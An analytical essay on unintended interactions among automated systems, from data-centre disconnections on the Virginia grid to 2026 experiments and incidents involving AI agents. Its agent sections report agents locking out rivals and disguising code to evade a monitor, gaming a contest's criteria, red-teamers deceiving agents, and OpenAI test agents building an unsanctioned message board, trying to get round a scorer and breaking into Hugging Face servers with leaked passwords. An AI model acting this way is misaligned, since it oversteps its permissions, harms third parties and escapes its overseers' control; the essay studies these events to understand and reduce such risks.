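A sudden drop in demand is a problem because a grid has to keep generation and consumption in balance. Generators speed up, and the frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off capacitors, which raise the voltage, to bring it down. NERC judged that neither change had endangered the grid. It was concerned, however, that engineers had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for a loss of demand on this scale, and that data centres were growing fast.

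Another loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in the same part of the grid on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, published a preliminary account of the 2026 event. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure caused automatic equipment to disconnect a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes the standard allows.

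Unlike the 2024 event, this one had a second wave. The first group of data centres affected the second through the grid's voltage, so the correlated response had started a feedback loop. The second wave was about 0.37 times as large as the first, which means the loop gain was well below 1 that morning. The gain could be higher in an area with more data centres or less equipment to hold the voltage down.

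Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Savalia rejects that explanation for 2024 and blames two uncoordinated protection systems. Savalia's explanation fits 2024 better, because the counting rule accounts for most of that loss. But PJM describes only a single fault in 2026. If there was only one dip, a rule that requires three cannot explain the first wave, and overly cautious voltage settings are a more likely cause.

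### Rules for equipment with many owners

AWS could switch off its Planner and Enactors everywhere because it owned them all. In Virginia, the utility controlled the reclosing, while each data-centre company controlled its own protection. NERC could not order the companies to change their settings because its standards did not apply to data centres.

In its 2025 review, NERC therefore advised the companies that run the grid to obtain computer models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand a fault could remove, and consider that possible loss when setting up automatic reclosing. It also recommended agreements on how fast large customers may reconnect, since a sudden return of demand can disturb the grid too.

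Progress after that was slow. NERC sent the industry an alert in September 2025, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) included a draft of a stronger alert, which listed seven "essential actions", including fault recorders at data centres and direct lines of communication with their operators. NERC issued this alert in May 2026. Grid companies had to report their responses to it, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

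On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year, along with criteria for deciding which data centres must register with it (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported in October that the draft rules cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In August, Savalia had described draft registration criteria that started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, which would have included many smaller sites.

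The most relevant requirement is for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a disturbance. A PJM manager said that the first standards would not set minimum requirements for it and that he expected NERC to add these in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that in November PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, citing the event of 22 July as a reason.

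Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, describe the version that PJM had proposed in September. A data centre could draw less power during a deep dip, but would have to return to more than 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering to within 10 per cent of normal. For dips covered by the rule, a data centre could no longer stay disconnected for hours until someone reconnected it.

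Egan and Choi also list the requirements of two utilities in PJM's region. Dominion, which serves Northern Virginia, requires large customers of this kind to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, a sequence close to what happened in July 2024. American Electric Power requires them to ride through only two voltage disturbances in a row, so a data centre that disconnects at the third could still meet the requirement.

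Existing data centres are harder to deal with. Savalia says that some lack the equipment to ride through such faults, and that some design changes would take years. The Texas grid operator's ride-through rules, in force since August 2026, exempt many sites that were operating or had signed a connection agreement before 14 November 2025. During a fault in Texas, older data centres may therefore still disconnect together while new ones nearby stay connected.

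## AI agents sharing an environment in 2026

The equipment in Virginia could only react to changes in voltage. An AI agent that encounters another automated system can also read its files, infer its purpose, switch it off or send it a message. Agents can therefore settle conflicts by agreement, but they can also sabotage one another or start joint projects nobody asked for. Researchers set up such encounters in several experiments in 2026, and in July more than a thousand of OpenAI's test agents found each other without being told to look.

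Much of the evidence about agents' motives comes from the reasoning a model writes out before each step. This text can explain an otherwise puzzling action, but it doesn't prove what caused the action.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic based one of its August 2026 experiments on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. It gave three copies of the same Claude model a virtual machine each and told each copy to translate the same Python backend (the server side of a web application) into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change, and at first none of them knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

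Somebody had given the agents conflicting instructions, but instead of inferring this, every model quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down rival processes, disabled one another's accounts, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to label its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

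Each agent's defence looked like an attack to the others, which created a feedback loop like the one Paul Bracken feared between nuclear powers. Unlike two countries' warning systems, the agents could ask each other what was going on, and some eventually did.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome: one agent won by force, usually by removing the others' access; all but one agent gave up; every agent accepted a truce; or the episode never settled. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two most capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

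That figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner, and that a model that is good at a task is not necessarily good at getting along with others. On a working system, even a brief lockout could do lasting damage.

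In many of the successful truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained their instructions to one another and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents dropped their users' instructions because of a test that a competitor had helped to design. This was more peaceful than a lockout, but asking a person was better, because only the people who gave the instructions could say which language they wanted.

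All three agents in an episode ran the same model. This may have made a truce easier, because a Mythos 5 agent that offered peace was writing to two others that would probably respond as it would. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would fare against a more aggressive model from another company.

### A flooded queue

In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

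Each agent had a sensible reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents compete for one place a second, and the system picks a request at random. If each agent asks once a second, each has a 10 per cent chance. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second raises its chance to 77 per cent (30 ÷ 39). Once the other nine do the same, each agent's chance is back to 10 per cent, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If one agent then returned to one request a second, it would almost never get a place.

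If rejecting a request also takes up capacity, the flood of requests reduces the number of jobs the system can complete, much as expired requests kept Amazon's lease manager busy during the 2025 outage. Anthropic does not say how many jobs an orderly queue would have accepted, so readers cannot work out from the figure of 117 how much capacity the flood wasted.

### Identical choices

The queue filled up partly because the agents all chose the same solution. Anthropic found that agents made similar choices even when they had almost unlimited freedom. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 each created a separate line of development named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half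 chose to build either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

Agents this similar tend to respond in the same way. Suppose each of 30 agents has a one in ten chance of making a certain bad choice. The chance that 18 or more make it at once is about one in 38 billion if they choose independently, but if they always choose alike, there is a one in ten chance that all 30 make it.

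Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do. The agents, which could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and lowered everyone's score.

Anthropic acknowledges that agents in ordinary use should vary more than this, because they will have different instructions and histories and run on models from different companies. But a shared event can remove much of that variety. A thousand customer-service agents with different histories may still respond alike when the same payment service fails, as the Waymo cars did when the traffic lights went out.

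### Groups that know less than their members

Communication doesn't necessarily help a group use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while decisive facts in favour of the right one were known only to individual agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After a discussion, a majority chose the right option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes in groups running Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36 per cent in groups running other models. Four agents voting at random would produce a correct majority about 31 per cent of the time, counting ties as failures.

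The agents were also vulnerable to false reports. In a separate test, one agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Greater suspicion would help in this test but could make the four-agent groups perform worse, because their members already gave too little weight to information that only one member had.

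Anthropic saw newer models avoid one kind of group failure by separating their work. It asked groups of up to 80 agents to write a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876, but few were accepted because changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which loosened the coupling, in Perrow's terms. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most changes accepted.

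### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and they used email and the chat service Discord to communicate with people and one another.

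The study looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur. Most of its eleven main cases involve a person deceiving a single agent, for instance by pretending to be its owner, so they are not unintended interactions among automated systems. In its best-known case of two agents affecting each other, the agents conversed for at least nine days.

In an earlier conversation, two agents called Ash and Flux seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and an alarmed owner shut Flux down. Shapira and colleagues later found that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more. They then tried to create a real loop and succeeded on the fourth attempt.

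In the first attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash was asked to monitor a file that each check would alter. It started two background programs with no instruction to stop and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison, but it corrected the mistake after about six minutes.

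In the fourth attempt, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange ran for at least nine days without needing further prompts from a user, and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

Each message produced exactly one reply, so the loop gain was 1, as at Chiodo and Müller's dinner party. If a third agent had had the same instruction, each message would have drawn two replies, and a single message would have led to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round.

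The nine-day exchange used 60,000 tokens, less than a single agent can use on one long task. The researcher had asked for the exchange, but the owners had not chosen it. Less predictably, the agents designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely, neither of which Shapira and colleagues had asked for.

Two other cases show how one agent can spread a problem to others. A researcher persuaded Ash to keep its rules in a document that the researcher could secretly edit, and Ash then sent the link to another agent without being asked. In a test after the two weeks, someone posing as Ash's owner made up a story about a dangerous man and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message.

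One agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast hidden instructions to others. In another case, an agent pointed out that a researcher was manipulating a second agent, and the two worked out a safety policy together. Contact between agents can therefore correct bad behaviour as well as spread it.

These agents rarely acted unless a person prompted them. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents in OpenAI's tests that summer were far more persistent.

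### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Over several days, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

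OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside account the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 agents' records and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged.

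Many agents had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not succeed in the intended way began looking for other ways, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that they all used.

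The agents turned this service into a message board, though OpenAI had provided it for another purpose. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

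The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden codes without attacking anything, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its code. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not check this. The agents repeated the false belief on the board as established fact, and spent much of their later effort trying to get round the nonexistent check.

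The work became highly organised. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their work. Agents developed rules for pausing a shared task or vetoing a plan. These rules did not always work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Some agents ended their own runs to find out how the scorer behaved, although they would never see the result.

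This search for information about the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to obtain files from the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data.

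A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

A similar message board had already appeared in May during training, when an agent that could not reach a file left a note asking others to upload it. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but the responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the following evening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging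 Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of its response did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

The outside investigation had limits that make some of its details less reliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly earlier starting date but say that nearly all of their data came from that week. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several mistakes and expect that others remain. The basic counts and the sequence of events are more reliable than the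 summaries of why agents acted, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them.

### Whether the group made its members worse

Being in a group can make an agent more able to do harm, more willing to do it, or both. The evidence for greater ability is strong. The agents used passwords and methods that others had posted, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents sharing the board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have reached alone.

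The agents' willingness to join the attack is harder to judge. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that being in a group seems to have made the agents behave worse. He cites an agent that recognised it was exceeding its task but gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. He thinks the attack spread as agents saw others taking part and treated this as a justification.

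The speed of recruitment fits that account. Wijk and colleagues found that participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. But the news also gave the agents a working method, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the influence of example and how much from the new opportunity.

Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually easy to persuade. The figures support this, since the 90 per cent refers only to the 533 agents active on the board during the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents in all, the 700 attackers would be 3.5 per cent of them. Agents acting alone had also tried to get round OpenAI's restrictions. On 8 May, four days before the first known message,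 one tried to break through the shared service to reach files for a spreadsheet task.

The agents' stated reasons for joining mostly concerned their task. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 89 as hoping to find a solution or other agents' work, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers. An agent could receive several labels, and the investigators did not check them closely.

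The agents that gave up their own runs offer better evidence of social influence. One still had a very large budget and wrote that stopping early "forfeits our chance", but it agreed to stop after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. An agent working alone would not have received that request. The influence was only partial, because the agent also reasoned that its own chance of success might already be close to zero.

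The group sometimes restrained its members too. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to join the attack and between three and six that considered alerting a human, though none did. Some said they had no way to report the problem, while others raised concerns on the board, as if it were the proper authority.

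OpenAI's training may explain part of this readiness to cooperate. The internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity had learned to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. Some agents had already used such channels during training, which OpenAI says reinforced the behaviour. If so, the agents already tended to help any agent they met, and they had 1,200 opportunities to do so on the board.

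To measure the group's effect properly, researchers would have to run the same model on the same impossible tasks with and without a communication channel between the agents. The outside investigators could not do this because they had no access to the main model, and OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues, which found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. He also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues on bad behaviour spreading between agents, which found the risk easy to reduce at present. Together with the Hugging Face case, these studies make it likely that agents behave somewhat worse in groups, but the size of the effect is unknown.

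### From test conditions to ordinary use

OpenAI's test differed from ordinary use in ways that made trouble more likely. Many tasks were impossible, some agents had budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products, and the company had switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Agents that could do more reasoning participated more in the board. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity, was already on sale in a more restricted form.

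OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary results, the tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it was testing for a kind of failure it already knew about. Even so, the drop is so large that the July participation rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary customers' agents.

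A hundredfold reduction could still leave many cases if enough agents are running. If one agent in 50 misbehaved under test conditions, one in 5,000 would do so after the reduction, or 200 in every million. Those 200 would be much less likely to meet, however, because cutting the number of misbehaving agents by a factor of 100 cuts the number of possible pairs among them by a factor of about 10,000. This helps in ordinary deployment as long as the agents misbehave independently, but less so if one fault pushes many of them in the same direction at once.

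Impossible tasks also occur outside tests. The agent that tried to reach outside files in May was working on a spreadsheet whose links it could not open, and OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. An office agent may face the same situation when a colleague moves a file or a password expires. Unlike the ExploitGym agents, it would normally have a person to ask.

Unsanctioned coordination was not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, saw copies of Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and use accounts that other agents had created. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one company's training caused the July incident. However, the institute's observations also came from a cybersecurity test, so they do not show how customers' agents behave.

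The three-agent conflict is easier to imagine in an ordinary office because it needed no impossible task or forbidden channel. Two managers could cause a similar conflict by giving their agents incompatible instructions for the same system. Anthropic had seen something similar in real use before it designed the experiment, but it does not say how often this happened or how badly it ended. The experiment gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. Agents without that control could still overwrite each other's work, but they would have fewer ways to escalate.

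## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Two office agents overwriting each other's work and a group of trading programs driving down a market are both unintended interactions, but they have little else in common. The table compares ten cases. The alarm of 3 June 1980 represents the nuclear cases, and the events of July 2024 in Virginia represent the power grid cases.

| Case | Owners | Signal that linked the systems | Mechanism | Time scale | Harm | What stopped it |
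|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honking Waymos, 2024 | One | Cars reversing nearby | Each car warned drivers who were not there | Seconds, repeated day and night | Lost sleep | Software changes, after several attempts |
| Booksellers, 2011 | Two | Each other's price | Feedback loop | One cycle a day for at least ten days | Almost none | Somebody noticed |
| German petrol stations, from 2017 | Many | Rivals' prices | Learned responses to price cuts | About a year | Margins about 9% higher at adopting stations | Nothing known |
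| Flash crash, 2010 | Many | Prices and trading volume | Feedback loop, then many firms withdrawing together | Minutes | Losses for those who sold near the bottom | Probably a five-second pause |
| American nuclear alarm, 1980 | One | Missile counts in a line-check message | False signal | Minutes | Bomber crews started their engines | Officers checked the sensor data |
| Welchia worm, 2003 | An unknown author and many network owners | Traffic on shared links | Thousands of copies sending pings at once | Days | Outages at the US Navy and elsewhere | Staff cleaned and patched computers |
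| AWS outage, 2025 | One | A shared address record | Actions in the wrong order, then backlogs | 14½ hours | Failures at AWS and its customers | Engineers repaired the record and limited incoming work |
| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Several | Dips in grid voltage | Correlated response | 82 seconds, then hours to reconnect | Sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand | Operators lowered the voltage |
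| Three-agent experiment, 2026 | One laboratory, three conflicting instructions | Changes to shared code | Conflict that became a feedback loop | Up to four hours | None outside the test | A truce, a surrender or a lockout, though some runs never settled |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | One company ran all the agents | Messages on an improvised board | Agents passed on methods and false beliefs | About five days | Intrusion into 41 production servers | A shutdown of many agents, then a lockout |

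### Conditions that are not necessary

Speed affects whether anyone can intervene in an interaction between systems, but a slow interaction can be just as unstable. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the booksellers' programs had changed their prices ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. They also suspect that a trading firm's managers would have needed longer than the 36 minutes of the flash crash to approve a response. But the booksellers' loop actually ran once a day, and each cycle raised prices by the same proportion as it would have at the faster rate. Petrol margins in Germany took about a year to rise.

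The slowest example that Chiodo and Müller give is model collapse. Companies train AI models on text from the internet, a growing share of which was generated by earlier models. Experiments have found that when models are trained on other models' output, each generation can become a little less varied and coherent than the one before. The models can affect each other this way without ever running at the same time. It is uncertain how much this harms commercial models, which have kept improving, but such a slow interaction can be hard to notice because each generation may change only a little.

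Unintended interactions do not require learning either. The booksellers' programs, the fund's selling algorithm and the data centres' dip counters all followed fixed rules. Systems that learn can also develop responses that nobody programmed, such as the punishment of price cuts in Calvano's experiments or the message board in OpenAI's tests.

Unintended interactions can also occur when one company runs all the systems involved, as Waymo, Amazon and OpenAI did. Having one owner does make an interaction easier to end. Amazon, for example, could switch off its Planner and Enactors everywhere.

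Systems can also interact badly when they know about each other. Chiodo and Müller stress the danger from systems that are unaware of each other, but they accept that algorithms can also cause problems when they interact knowingly. The Waymos did not recognise one another, but the software at German petrol stations could track every rival's price. In the three-agent experiment, the agents began to sabotage one another only after each noticed that something else was changing its code. They had no explanation for one another's behaviour, and many of the truces began when they exchanged explanations.

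### Two features that recur

Two other features are more widely shared. One is that a system responds without limit to a signal that another system can change. Bordeebook's program had no maximum price, the fund's algorithm had no minimum price, and nothing in Welchia limited its pings when a network was full. In each case, one system could push another much further than its owner would have wanted.

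Some of the other systems did have limits on each participant, but not on the combined response. A Waymo can only sound its horn, and a data centre can disconnect only once. But nobody had capped how many data centres could leave the grid at the same moment, how many trading firms could pause together, or how much capacity Amazon's load balancers could remove.

Two cases don't fit even this broader version. Collusive petrol prices have a natural ceiling, because a station that charges more than the monopoly price loses money. The AWS outage began with steps taken in the wrong order, which no limit on quantity would have prevented.

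The other possible common feature is that nobody was responsible for how the systems behaved together. This fits the booksellers and largely fits Virginia, where the utility had no authority over the data centres' settings. It does not fit Waymo, Amazon, OpenAI and NORAD, which were responsible for their own systems. But formal responsibility did not mean that anyone was watching the joint behaviour. NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending out, and OpenAI's leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

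The cases that ended fastest were those in which a person or system was already monitoring the combined result and could act on it. The futures exchange had an automatic rule for sudden price moves, the command posts had direct sensor data, and grid operators monitor frequency and voltage constantly. All three cases were under control within minutes. Nobody was monitoring the booksellers' prices, which climbed until somebody happened to look. Monitoring is not enough without the power to act. A German government unit receives every petrol price, but tacit collusion is not illegal in most jurisdictions.

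These comparisons are suggestive, but ten well-known cases cannot establish a general rule. Both features are also very common in systems that cause no trouble. Most programs on the internet respond to signals that other programs can change, and few groups of programs have an overall manager. Estimating how much either feature raises the risk would also require counting the deployments that had it and ran without incident.

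### Sorting the cases by their goals

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the systems' goals and whether people want the systems to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or stay apart.

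Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with an experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, chose how cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on the American convention of moving right and the other on the Indian convention of moving left. Each convention works among drivers who share it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with only two for untrained copies.

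The Waymos and Amazon's Enactors also fit the category of miscoordination. Each group had one owner and one purpose. Amazon ran three Enactors for robustness, so that the others could continue if one failed. Hammond and colleagues list this as a reason to give several agents the same task.

The three-agent experiment is a clear case of conflict because the agents had incompatible instructions. The flooded job queue is another, because the agents competed for places. A 2024 benchmark called GovSim tested 15 language models on similar problems, such as fishing from a shared lake. Hammond and colleagues report that the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, but the flooded queue suggests that newer ones have not entirely solved the problem.

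Hammond and colleagues class the German petrol stations as a case of collusion, although fast price matching without reward and punishment could also explain the higher margins. The Hugging Face break-in also fits their definition, which includes agents whose goals are compatible but whose developers do not want them to work together. They had warned in 2025 that such agents might jointly get round safeguards.

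The remaining cases fit the three categories poorly. In their own table of examples, Hammond and colleagues assign the flash crash to none of them. They instead give it two "risk factors", conditions that can cause trouble whatever the agents want. One is network effects, in which a small change spreads through connected systems, and the other is destabilising dynamics, which include feedback loops. The booksellers technically qualify as a conflict, since both would have done better at a sensible price, but neither program was working against the other. The loop gain explains more about that case than the sellers' goals do. In Virginia, disconnecting did the data centres little harm but caused difficulty for the grid. Welchia's copies shared a purpose, but whether they failed at it depends on what their unknown author wanted.

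Of these cases, the nuclear alarms are the weakest fit. The officers who received the false digits in June 1980 cooperated well, so that alarm is better described as error propagation than as miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues list error propagation under network effects. The Soviet alarm of 1983 barely qualifies as an interaction, since the mistake arose inside one satellite system.

Hammond and colleagues count automated nuclear deterrence as a source of conflict, but their concern is with systems that commit a country to retaliate. The loop of mutual alerts that Paul Bracken feared would also count as conflict, but it remains hypothetical. The false alarms therefore belong with the other cases mainly because of how the signals spread and what they might have set off.

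Manheim's scheme instead defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent harms its own results because of what other agents do. His category of "accidental steering" fits the booksellers and the flash crash better than miscoordination, conflict or collusion do. But his definition leaves out the petrol stations, which profited at motorists' expense, and three of his other four categories involve an opponent who exploits the victim.

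Classifying cases by goals works best for AI agents, which can change their methods while pursuing the same aim. Classifying by mechanism is more informative for programs with fixed rules, because such a program does the same thing whether its owner wants to compete or cooperate.

### Whether the danger grows with the square of the number of systems

Chiodo and Müller argue that the danger will grow much faster than the number of systems. If every one of *N* systems can interact with every other, the number of pairs is

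½ × (*N*² − *N*)

If twenty people each shake hands once with everyone else, they make 190 handshakes. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Chiodo and Müller suppose that the number of uncontrolled or unmonitored systems rises 50-fold in five years, which they consider reasonable given the spread of AI. The number of interactions would then rise by a factor of about 50 × 50, or 2,500.

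The same arithmetic makes partial regulation look effective. By that calculation, controlling 10 per cent of the systems removes 19 per cent of the uncontrolled interactions, and controlling 70 per cent removes 91 per cent. This assumes that an interaction is safe once either side is under control. That seems to have been true of the booksellers, whose prices could not keep climbing after one of them changed its pricing. But a properly controlled data centre would not be safe if all the others nearby disconnected at once.

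Chiodo and Müller acknowledge that not all interactions add to the risk in the same way. This weakens their argument more than they suggest, because most pairs of systems never affect each other. A program that prices textbooks has no effect on a relay in Virginia. If each of *N* systems interacts with only *k* others, there are *N* × *k* ÷ 2 interacting pairs, so 50 times as many systems produce only 50 times as many interactions.

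The number of interacting pairs depends on where new systems are added. Suppose 100 separate markets each have two pricing programs, making 100 interacting pairs. If there were fifty times as many markets of the same size, there would be 5,000 pairs. If the new programs joined the existing markets instead, each market would have 100 programs and 4,950 pairs. The total would be 495,000 pairs, a 4,950-fold increase, which is nearly twice the increase that Chiodo and Müller predict.

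Wikipedia offers a rough check on which pattern is more realistic. Volunteers there run bots, which are programs that correct hyperlinks, remove vandalism and do other routine editing. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) recorded which bots had undone each other's edits in 13 language editions. It counted such pairs as linked and measured clustering, which is how often two bots linked to the same third bot are also linked to each other. If links were placed at random, clustering would roughly equal the share of all possible pairs that are linked. On the English Wikipedia, clustering was 0.43, or 19 times the random level. The random level was therefore about 0.023, which means that only about 2 per cent of the roughly 50,000 possible pairs of bots had ever undone each other's work.

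The same calculation for the other editions shows that a larger share of pairs interacted where there were fewer bots, so each bot had about the same number of partners in every edition. The English edition had 319 bots with about 7 partners each, and the Romanian edition had 104 bots with about 9 each. Across all 13 editions, the average ranged from about 7 to 13 and did not clearly rise with the number of bots. The number of interacting pairs therefore seems to grow in proportion to *N*, not to its square. This is only an estimate from rounded figures, and it covers one kind of interaction among bots with narrow tasks. General-purpose AI agents could affect many more of the systems around them.

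The number of pairs can also be a poor measure of potential harm. When a thousand robotaxis request help at once, the harm comes from one overloaded support desk rather than half a million separate interactions. The load grows only in proportion to the fleet, but the trouble begins suddenly once the load exceeds the desk's capacity. Adding systems can even make a market safer. Calvano's pricing programs colluded less with four sellers than with two, and more buyers in the futures market would have softened the flash crash. A 50-fold increase in the number of systems is a good reason to expect more unintended interactions, but not 2,500 times as much harm.

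### Wikipedia's bots and the missing successes

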